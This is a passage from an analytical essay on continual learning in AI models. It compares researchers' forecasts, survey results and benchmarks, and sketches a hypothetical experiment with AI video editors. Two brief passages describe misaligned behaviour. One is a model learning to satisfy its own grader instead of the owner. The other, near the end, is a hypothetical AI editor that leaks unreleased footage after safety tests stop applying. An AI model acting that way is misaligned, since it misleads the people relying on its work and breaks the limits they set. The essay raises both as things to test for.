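Millidge thought that a model trained continuously eventually stops improving because it cannot stay both flexible and stable. This is why developers keep starting again with a new base model. The three expected the time between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day or even an hour. Zhang thought continual learning would really be solved only when releases came that often. That solution would need none of the four proposals, but every customer would still get the same model.

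None of this led Millidge or Schulman to forecast long timelines. Millidge listed unsolved continual learning among the reasons superintelligence might not exist in 2036, but he told Patel he thought this unlikely. Schulman agreed with the explanation and added that each new model amazes people for about a month and then begins to feel dumb, a cycle that might repeat more often than anyone expects. 张 reports that Schulman still expected AI to outperform top human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer in perhaps three to four years. Neither based his forecast on a particular way of updating weights.

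### Predictions from the large labs

Dario Amodei said that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", but he did not tie the remark to any method. Transformer dates the remark to August 2025 and other accounts to July. It may come from his interview on Big Technology Podcast (2025), which premiered on 30 July. He called continual learning "another of those problems", so he may have been thinking of earlier obstacles that proved easier than they looked. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that learning on the job had obvious advantages but would introduce new alignment problems. Anthropic might therefore be slow to release a method even if it had a working one.

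In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, said that continual learning would "probably" be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) attributes the prediction to the No Priors podcast but quotes it without the "probably".

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, his prediction has not come true by Patel's standard. In August, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still treated continual learning as a future development, and in late November Patel still could not use GPT-6 as his video editor. A solution might exist in an unreleased model, since Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before the public could.

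"Satisfying" could also mean something less demanding. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, decided in February 2026 that the problem was "more tractable than I realized" after using the coding agents Codex 5.3 and Opus 4.6. He found that Opus would look through his old projects before starting a new one. It would notice, for example, that a dataset had caused trouble two months earlier and plan around it. Ball saw this as a kind of on-the-job learning that needed no new architecture. He changed his mind because of a released product, and none of the four proposals played a part. The same month, Mowshowitz predicted that skills files and context would solve continual learning well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. If Douglas had that sort of solution in mind, he was partly right, at least about programming.

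Andrej Karpathy's estimate of "about a decade", from October 2025, covers more than continual learning. He was explaining why agents such as Claude and Codex could not yet do an employee's work, and besides the lack of continual learning he listed their limited intelligence, trouble with images and other media, and inability to use a computer properly. Transformer reports that he separately estimated continual learning to be "three or four or five" big papers away, which could mean a much shorter wait for that one ability. Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, but this was a judgment about the problem, not about any method for solving it.

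Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, praised nested learning and mentioned that Google could build its predecessor, Titans, into future Gemini models, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. He was talking about his own company's work and described only a possibility. Still, a leading lab's use of such a design in its main product would be much stronger evidence for it than another test on a small model.

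### The overhang argument

The same essay, from January 2026, makes the clearest case that the proposals themselves should shorten timelines. It describes an overhang, a stock of unused ability that one missing piece would release. The missing piece is a pathway between a model's two kinds of memory, its context and its weights. The writer thinks Titans and nested learning show that such a pathway may be closer than people assume. Once developers build it, the gains could come quickly because both kinds of memory are already so powerful.

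The essay compares continual learning with reinforcement learning. METR found that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, but there is evidence that from 2024 it doubled every four to five months. Many people credit reinforcement learning with this speedup, and the writer thinks continual learning could cause a similar one. The argument gives no date and depends on the techniques working at scale. It is unusual among these forecasts because it would fail if all four proposals were dead ends and nothing similar replaced them.

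Cost is one reason to expect a slower change. Companies save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights together, and they lose this saving if each customer has different weights. In his August predictions, Patel estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A single user with a private copy might pay a hundred times as much for each answer. The overhang essay also predicts that the first uses will be updates that many people share, or custom models for large companies. Editing video for a small channel would be among the last jobs to benefit, unless what the model learned could fit into something as small as a LoRA adapter.

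A reader of the essay raised a different objection. Developers train long-context models on books, documents and snippets joined together, which rarely show anyone failing, getting feedback and doing better. The reader suggested that Titans might already be capable of a crude kind of continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on suitable examples. One answer is a design that tends to learn continually even without such examples, and the reader thought TTT-E2E came closest. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the proposals, but it is an anonymous reader's opinion, not an experimental result.

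### A small survey with wide disagreement

In 2026, the writers of a series on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers, among them Nikola Jurkovic of METR and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research. They published answers from nine people, four of them anonymous, and called the survey fairly low-effort. Everyone could skip questions, so some results come from only six or seven answers:

- Five of seven gave less than a 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30%.
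- Four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner, and three of those four gave more than 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI able to do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or most of the world's paid work by value.

On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. So few people answered that the medians are weak evidence of what AI safety researchers in general believe, but the spread shows that well-informed people can give nearly opposite forecasts.

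Some of the disagreement was about what the questions meant. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back from wider use by cost, reliability or security. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years. A third suggested that AI companies might be much closer than the survey assumed, because their internal agents already share so much through code and skills files. Two people pointed out that the survey's definition seemed to exclude that kind of learning. The forecasting questions were about continually learning agents in general, so the answers don't show how respondents judged the four proposals.

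### Forecasts and verdicts compared

The table lists the main forecasts beside the verdicts on named proposals. "No" in the fourth column means the statement was about continual learning or AI progress in general, and "none" in the last column means the statement includes no view of the four proposals. "Insufficient" means the proposal would not be enough on its own, and "unnecessary" means AI could do without updating its weights while in use.

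| Person | Date | Claim | Proposal named? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of humanlike learning on the job by 2032 | No | None |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | No | None |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | Automated AI research will probably come before humanlike sample efficiency | No | None |
| Amodei | July or August 2025 | Continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems" | No | None |
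| Lambert | August 2025 | Better context may feel like rapid adaptation by 2027 | No | Unnecessary, for weight updates in general |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix agents' faults, including this one | No | None |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Their method is "a promising path" | Memory layers | Promising (own work) |
| Zweiger | November 2025 | Fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off" | Self-editing | Insufficient so far (own work) |
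| Sutskever | Late 2025 | The lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck | No | None |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Probably solved in a satisfying way in 2026 | No | None |
| Dean | By January 2026 | Google could use Titans in future Gemini models | Titans, the predecessor of nested learning | Promising (own company's work) |
| Behrouz | By early 2026 | His results might be enough, "but I doubt that" | Nested learning | Insufficient (own work) |
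| Liu | Early 2026 | "Not a breakthrough" | Nested learning | Incremental |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context will be good enough | No | Unnecessary, for weight updates in general |
| Song and colleagues | 2026 | The evidence does not yet show memory of what users say | Test-time training | Insufficient so far |
| Patel | June 2026 | Models might learn from deployment by the end of 2027, and architecture is not the main bottleneck | No | None |
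| Millidge | September 2026 | Unsolved continual learning could help explain a 2036 without superintelligence, which is unlikely | No | None |
| Schulman | September 2026 | AI passes top experts at computer-based work in three to four years | No | None |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | No | None |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | No | None |

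## What evidence would change minds

Few of these forecasts came with a test that could prove them wrong. Nobody can score Douglas's prediction for 2026, for example, without knowing what he would have called satisfying. But Patel, Liu, Javed and Greenblatt have each described what a system that learns on the job should be able to do. They all described learning in general, so the tests below are evidence about one of the four proposals only if the tested system uses that proposal.

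### Turning the arguments into tests

Patel's test, from his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, is whether an AI video editor knows the job as well after six months as a human would. He applied the same standard to other white-collar work, but did not say who would judge this or how. A fair version would start a human editor and an AI editor in the same week and give both the same feedback. After six months, Patel would choose between their cuts without knowing who made them. Someone would also have to repeat the test in other jobs, such as bookkeeping.

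If a frozen model with notes passed the test, Patel's third premise, that notes cannot replace this kind of learning, would be false, though his forecast could still be right. If a model passed next year by updating its weights, he would have been wrong that a method was years away, but one early success would be consistent with his forecast of even odds by 2032.

Patel's claim that stalled progress would leave most white-collar jobs intact is harder to test, because progress did not stall. He could approximate the test by giving Claude 4 Opus, the model he had in 2025, the best notes and tools of 2026. He wrote that the model could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person because it never learned his preferences. If better tools made that person unnecessary, Mowshowitz's objection to the first premise would look much stronger.

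Greenblatt thought that something other than a lack of learning on the job held models back on most useful tasks. An employer could check this by comparing a model with two people, one in the first three hours of a job and one who has done it for six months. If the model does worse than the newcomer, it has a problem that learning on the job would not fix. If it does better than the newcomer but worse than the experienced worker, it probably lacks what the experienced worker has learned.

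In the comments under the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt said models learn on the job less well than people because they have lower sample efficiency and less robust self-verification. An employer could measure sample efficiency by counting how many corrections it takes to stop a mistake. Robust self-verification is the ability to tell good work from bad even after the model has trained on its own judgments. Suppose a model's grades for its own cuts match the owner's 80% of the time. If, after training on those grades, it approves 95% of its new cuts but the owner likes only 60%, it has learned to satisfy its own grader instead of the owner. Greenblatt thinks both shortfalls are shrinking, so it would count against his view if newer models needed as many corrections as old ones and misjudged their own work as often.

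Liu told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to gather its own data, work out what problem it faces, and add knowledge without overwriting what it had. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) gives a more formal standard along these lines. Nobody tells the system which task it is doing or when one task ends and another begins. It runs without resets that would erase the effects of its actions, and it keeps updating throughout. According to the paper, labels would give the system unfair help, because a task's name can indicate how to behave and the end of a task can indicate when to consolidate. An AI video editor, for example, would have to notice for itself that this week's footage was a comedy special.

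Liu's requirements could prove stricter than employers need. A model that did a job well for six months, using data people had prepared for it, would fail his test but still replace a worker. His verdict on nested learning is easier to overturn. It would be too harsh if a large model built that way kept a useful skill for months when ordinary fine-tuning lost it.

Javed wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, using only the stream of experience he gives it. He also told Sequoia Capital that people who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. A good test would therefore reverse something the model had long relied on, as well as adding new facts. If somebody passed such a test by updating an existing model, which Javed doubts is possible, that would meet his standard and undermine his plan.

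Lambert and Mowshowitz think that context and notes can let a model keep learning without changes to its weights. A fair test would give a frozen model everything they ask for, including a searchable archive of past work, good tools and plenty of computation. If it stopped improving after two months while a copy that updated its weights kept getting better, context would not be enough. The test has to run for months, because GPT-6 Astra has already matched people at learning games that last minutes. Failure with poor notes would prove little, since Lambert's complaint is that almost nobody gives models enough context. But supporters should agree beforehand on what good notes are, because otherwise they could dismiss any failure by blaming the notes.

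The speed of improvement could show whether Kokotajlo's or Patel's forecast is more accurate. Kokotajlo wrote in his Dwarkesh Podcast comment that the *AI 2027* scenario has a "janky unprincipled solution" early in 2027 and something more elegant by the middle of that year. Patel also expected a broken version first, so a clumsy product in spring 2027 would fit both views. A product that was still clumsy two years later would favour Patel's.

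### What Cursor's Tab model has learned

The closest thing to a deployed test is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from whether they accept them. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects this feedback from many users and makes one update from the whole batch.

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel counts Tab among the online learning models that companies have successfully shipped. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Tab is an example of continual learning, and he thinks Composer is another. Both therefore accept that a released model's weights can change through use, but they find Tab too limited, for different reasons.

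Patel's reason is sample efficiency. One session may give a person more than enough to learn from, but gradient updates extract so little from each example that a model needs millions of sessions that teach the same thing. Javed's main concern is interference. Updating a whole model on one example in the obvious way damages what the model already knew. Training on a large batch avoids this, but then each user has to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model learns.

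By a rough calculation, Tab is far from learning one person's job. If a busy programmer makes 1,000 requests a day (an assumed figure), Tab's 400 million daily requests are equivalent to those of 400,000 programmers. One programmer would need almost 1,100 years to give Tab as much feedback as it now gets in a day.

Tab may not need that much feedback. Cursor could test this by training copies on a tenth, a thousandth and a millionth of it. Patel's explanation would look right if the copies with less data learned nothing but kept their old skills, and Javed's would look right if they learned from the feedback but lost other skills. Song and colleagues ran into both problems when they taught small models access codes.

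Sonya Huang suggested to Javed that common skills could be stored in the weights while context handled personal preferences. He replied that context could hold some of what a model learns, but that the weights would still have to change. Huang's arrangement suits Tab because a programmer's conventions are usually visible in the surrounding code, while a host's taste in pauses is not visible in new footage. Tab also gets feedback on each suggestion within moments, whereas an editor may wait days for one comment on hundreds of decisions. Neither Patel nor Javed connected Tab to any of the four proposals, so its success does not support any of them.

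### Benchmarks that measure improvement

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a product's improvement comes from experience, because its developer changes other things too. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect with six series of related problems. An AI has to fix bugs in one codebase, map radio channels, estimate patients' survival, query an unfamiliar database, play poker against an opponent with bad habits, and forecast furniture sales. Snorkel AI's page on the benchmark lists 301 problems, from 12 in sales to 120 in poker.

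In the database series, the AI answers 40 questions about product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names and stored some prices in cents and others in dollars. The AI can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the AI has learned becomes false.

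Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once with a reset before every problem. They then calculate:

*gain = (average score with memory − average score with resets) ÷ (best possible score − average score with resets)*

If a system scores 0.2 with resets and 0.4 with memory, and the best possible score is 1, its gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%. Any skill with databases that the model already had does not count toward the gain. The table shows the main results and the average cost of a full run.

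| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history, in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Its own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| The full history, in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Memories that the Mem0 software saves and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A playbook of advice (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

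Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of the playbook and of the notepads that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 kept. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad than with its full history (9.4% against 6.2%), and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 tied with plain context on gain. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly, Mem0 is ahead by 22.4% to 18.9%. Systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them. Sonnet's notepad carried the most over when conditions changed but was worse at taking in new information.

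The benchmark mainly tests Patel's third premise, and the results are mixed. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gained less from their own notes than from the full history, as Patel would expect. But frozen models improved with experience, at least over series short enough to keep mostly in context. The benchmark cannot test his first premise, because its designers chose only tasks in which experience should help. It could test the fourth, that there is no obvious way to add online learning, but Asawa and colleagues have not yet tried a system that updates its weights. They hope other researchers will contribute such systems, including test-time training.

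A gain of 25% is also hard to judge, because Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks. If experts gained 30%, the best system would be close to human performance, but if they gained 90%, Patel would have strong evidence for his complaint.

The paper's models are no longer the newest. In a podcast episode about the benchmark, Snorkel AI reports that Anthropic's Fable outperformed systems built on Opus and Sonnet after training to manage its memory better. Lambert would expect that kind of progress. Asawa bets that learning in the weights will have a higher ceiling than context management, which he thinks "just won't scale as well." He was judging the general approach rather than any of the four proposals.

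A low gain can also mean that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by building streams of tasks in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. For example, a program that cleans up dates in one task might be needed again five tasks later. The paper compares these streams with ordinary ones, which don't guarantee any overlap, and measures how much earlier experience improves later results in coding, research and language tasks.

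Different memory designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary streams, but the controlled streams showed clearer differences in how well they learned new things. Memory often helped little on the ordinary streams and on tasks held back for testing, and it sometimes made results worse.

AgentCL also tests the third premise, because Shu and colleagues evaluated only memory kept outside the weights. Its controlled streams, in which later tasks reuse earlier work, come close to the cumulative learning that Lampinen considers the real gap. But office work isn't arranged that way, so the weak results on ordinary streams may better indicate how models would perform in a job, and those results support Patel's view.

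*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests both search and training on news, changes to open-source programming interfaces, and users' evolving preferences. It finds systematic failures in both, so Patel's critics cannot yet cite either as the solution. Epoch AI has a test that resembles the saxophone lessons in Patel's analogy. A model plays the game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times, and only its last two attempts count. Whenever the software condenses the history, the model can keep specific details only through its notes. If scores rose steadily from one attempt to the next, notes would be working better than the analogy suggests.

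### Three AI editors over six months

These tests are all much shorter than the six months Patel had in mind. *MetaClaw* (2026) is longer than most, with 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays, or about two months of office work. In its 30-day part, the agent learns how its previous answer did before it attempts the next question.

A full-length experiment might use three copies of one model to edit a weekly show for 26 weeks:

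- **The frozen copy** has only its standing instructions.
- **The copy with notes** is also frozen, but it can write notes and search an archive of past cuts and comments.
- **The updating copy** has no archive. It changes its weights every week, using the owner's comments.

All three copies get the same footage and feedback, and the owner reviews their edits without knowing which copy made them. The score for new work is the share of edits the owner keeps. A fixed test on other tasks, such as subtitling, measures how much of its original ability each copy retains. All the numbers in this table are invented.

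| Copy | New work, month 1 | New work, month 3 | New work, month 6 | Old skills kept | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | $10 |
| With notes | 56% | 68% | 70% | 99% | $25 |
| Updating | 52% | 66% | 80% | 90% | $60 |

Suppose a human editor who started in the same week reaches 85%. By the formula from Continual Learning Bench, the copy with notes has a gain of 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, in month 6, and the updating copy has a gain of 60%. Notes raise the score faster at first but add only two points in the last three months, while weight updates add 14. If the notes were good, this result would count against Lambert and Mowshowitz.

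It would not show that weight updates are sufficient. The updating copy is still behind the person and has lost a tenth of its old skills, so it fails Liu's third requirement. The owner might also reasonably choose notes, because the last ten points cost an extra $35 per episode.

Other results would support other positions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The frozen copy matches the human from the start | The job never needed learning, which counts against Patel's first premise |
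| The copy with notes matches the human by month 6 | Lambert and Mowshowitz, against the third premise |
| Only the updating copy matches the human, and it keeps its old skills | Patel on the third premise, but not on the fourth |
| The updating copy improves but loses many old skills | Javed's warning about simple updates to existing models |
| Both learning copies level off far below the human | Patel, and probably Greenblatt's view that sample efficiency and self-checking matter most |
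| The updating copy improves only with data from thousands of channels | Patel's and Javed's complaint about Tab |

One channel could give a misleading result by chance, so the experiment would need perhaps a dozen. The owners should also change their minds about something important in month 4, to test which copies can stop following an old rule.

At the end, each copy should move to a second channel. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures the benefit of earlier training as the model's score on a new stage before any training on it, minus the original model's score. If the original model gets 50% on the second channel and the experienced one starts at 58%, six months of work has raised its starting score by eight points. Sutton and Lampinen would both want to see that gain grow with each new channel.

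The release of a new model halfway through would complicate the comparison. The owner could use the notes with the newer model immediately, but an adapter trained for the old model would not normally work with the new one. If the newer model with the old notes outperformed the copy that kept updating its weights, frequent releases could be more useful than learning in the weights.

Tests of whether a model keeps its old abilities should also cover safety. Yejin Choi, who has since co-founded Noeri, warned at Davos that once a model learns after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore," according to Transformer. An AI editor could keep its subtitling skills but start leaking unreleased footage, and the other scores would not show that failure.

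The updating copy would have to use a particular method, so a failure would be evidence only against that method. If it trained a LoRA adapter on its own self-edits and failed, nested learning could still work. A success would be more informative, because one working method is enough to refute Patel's fourth premise.
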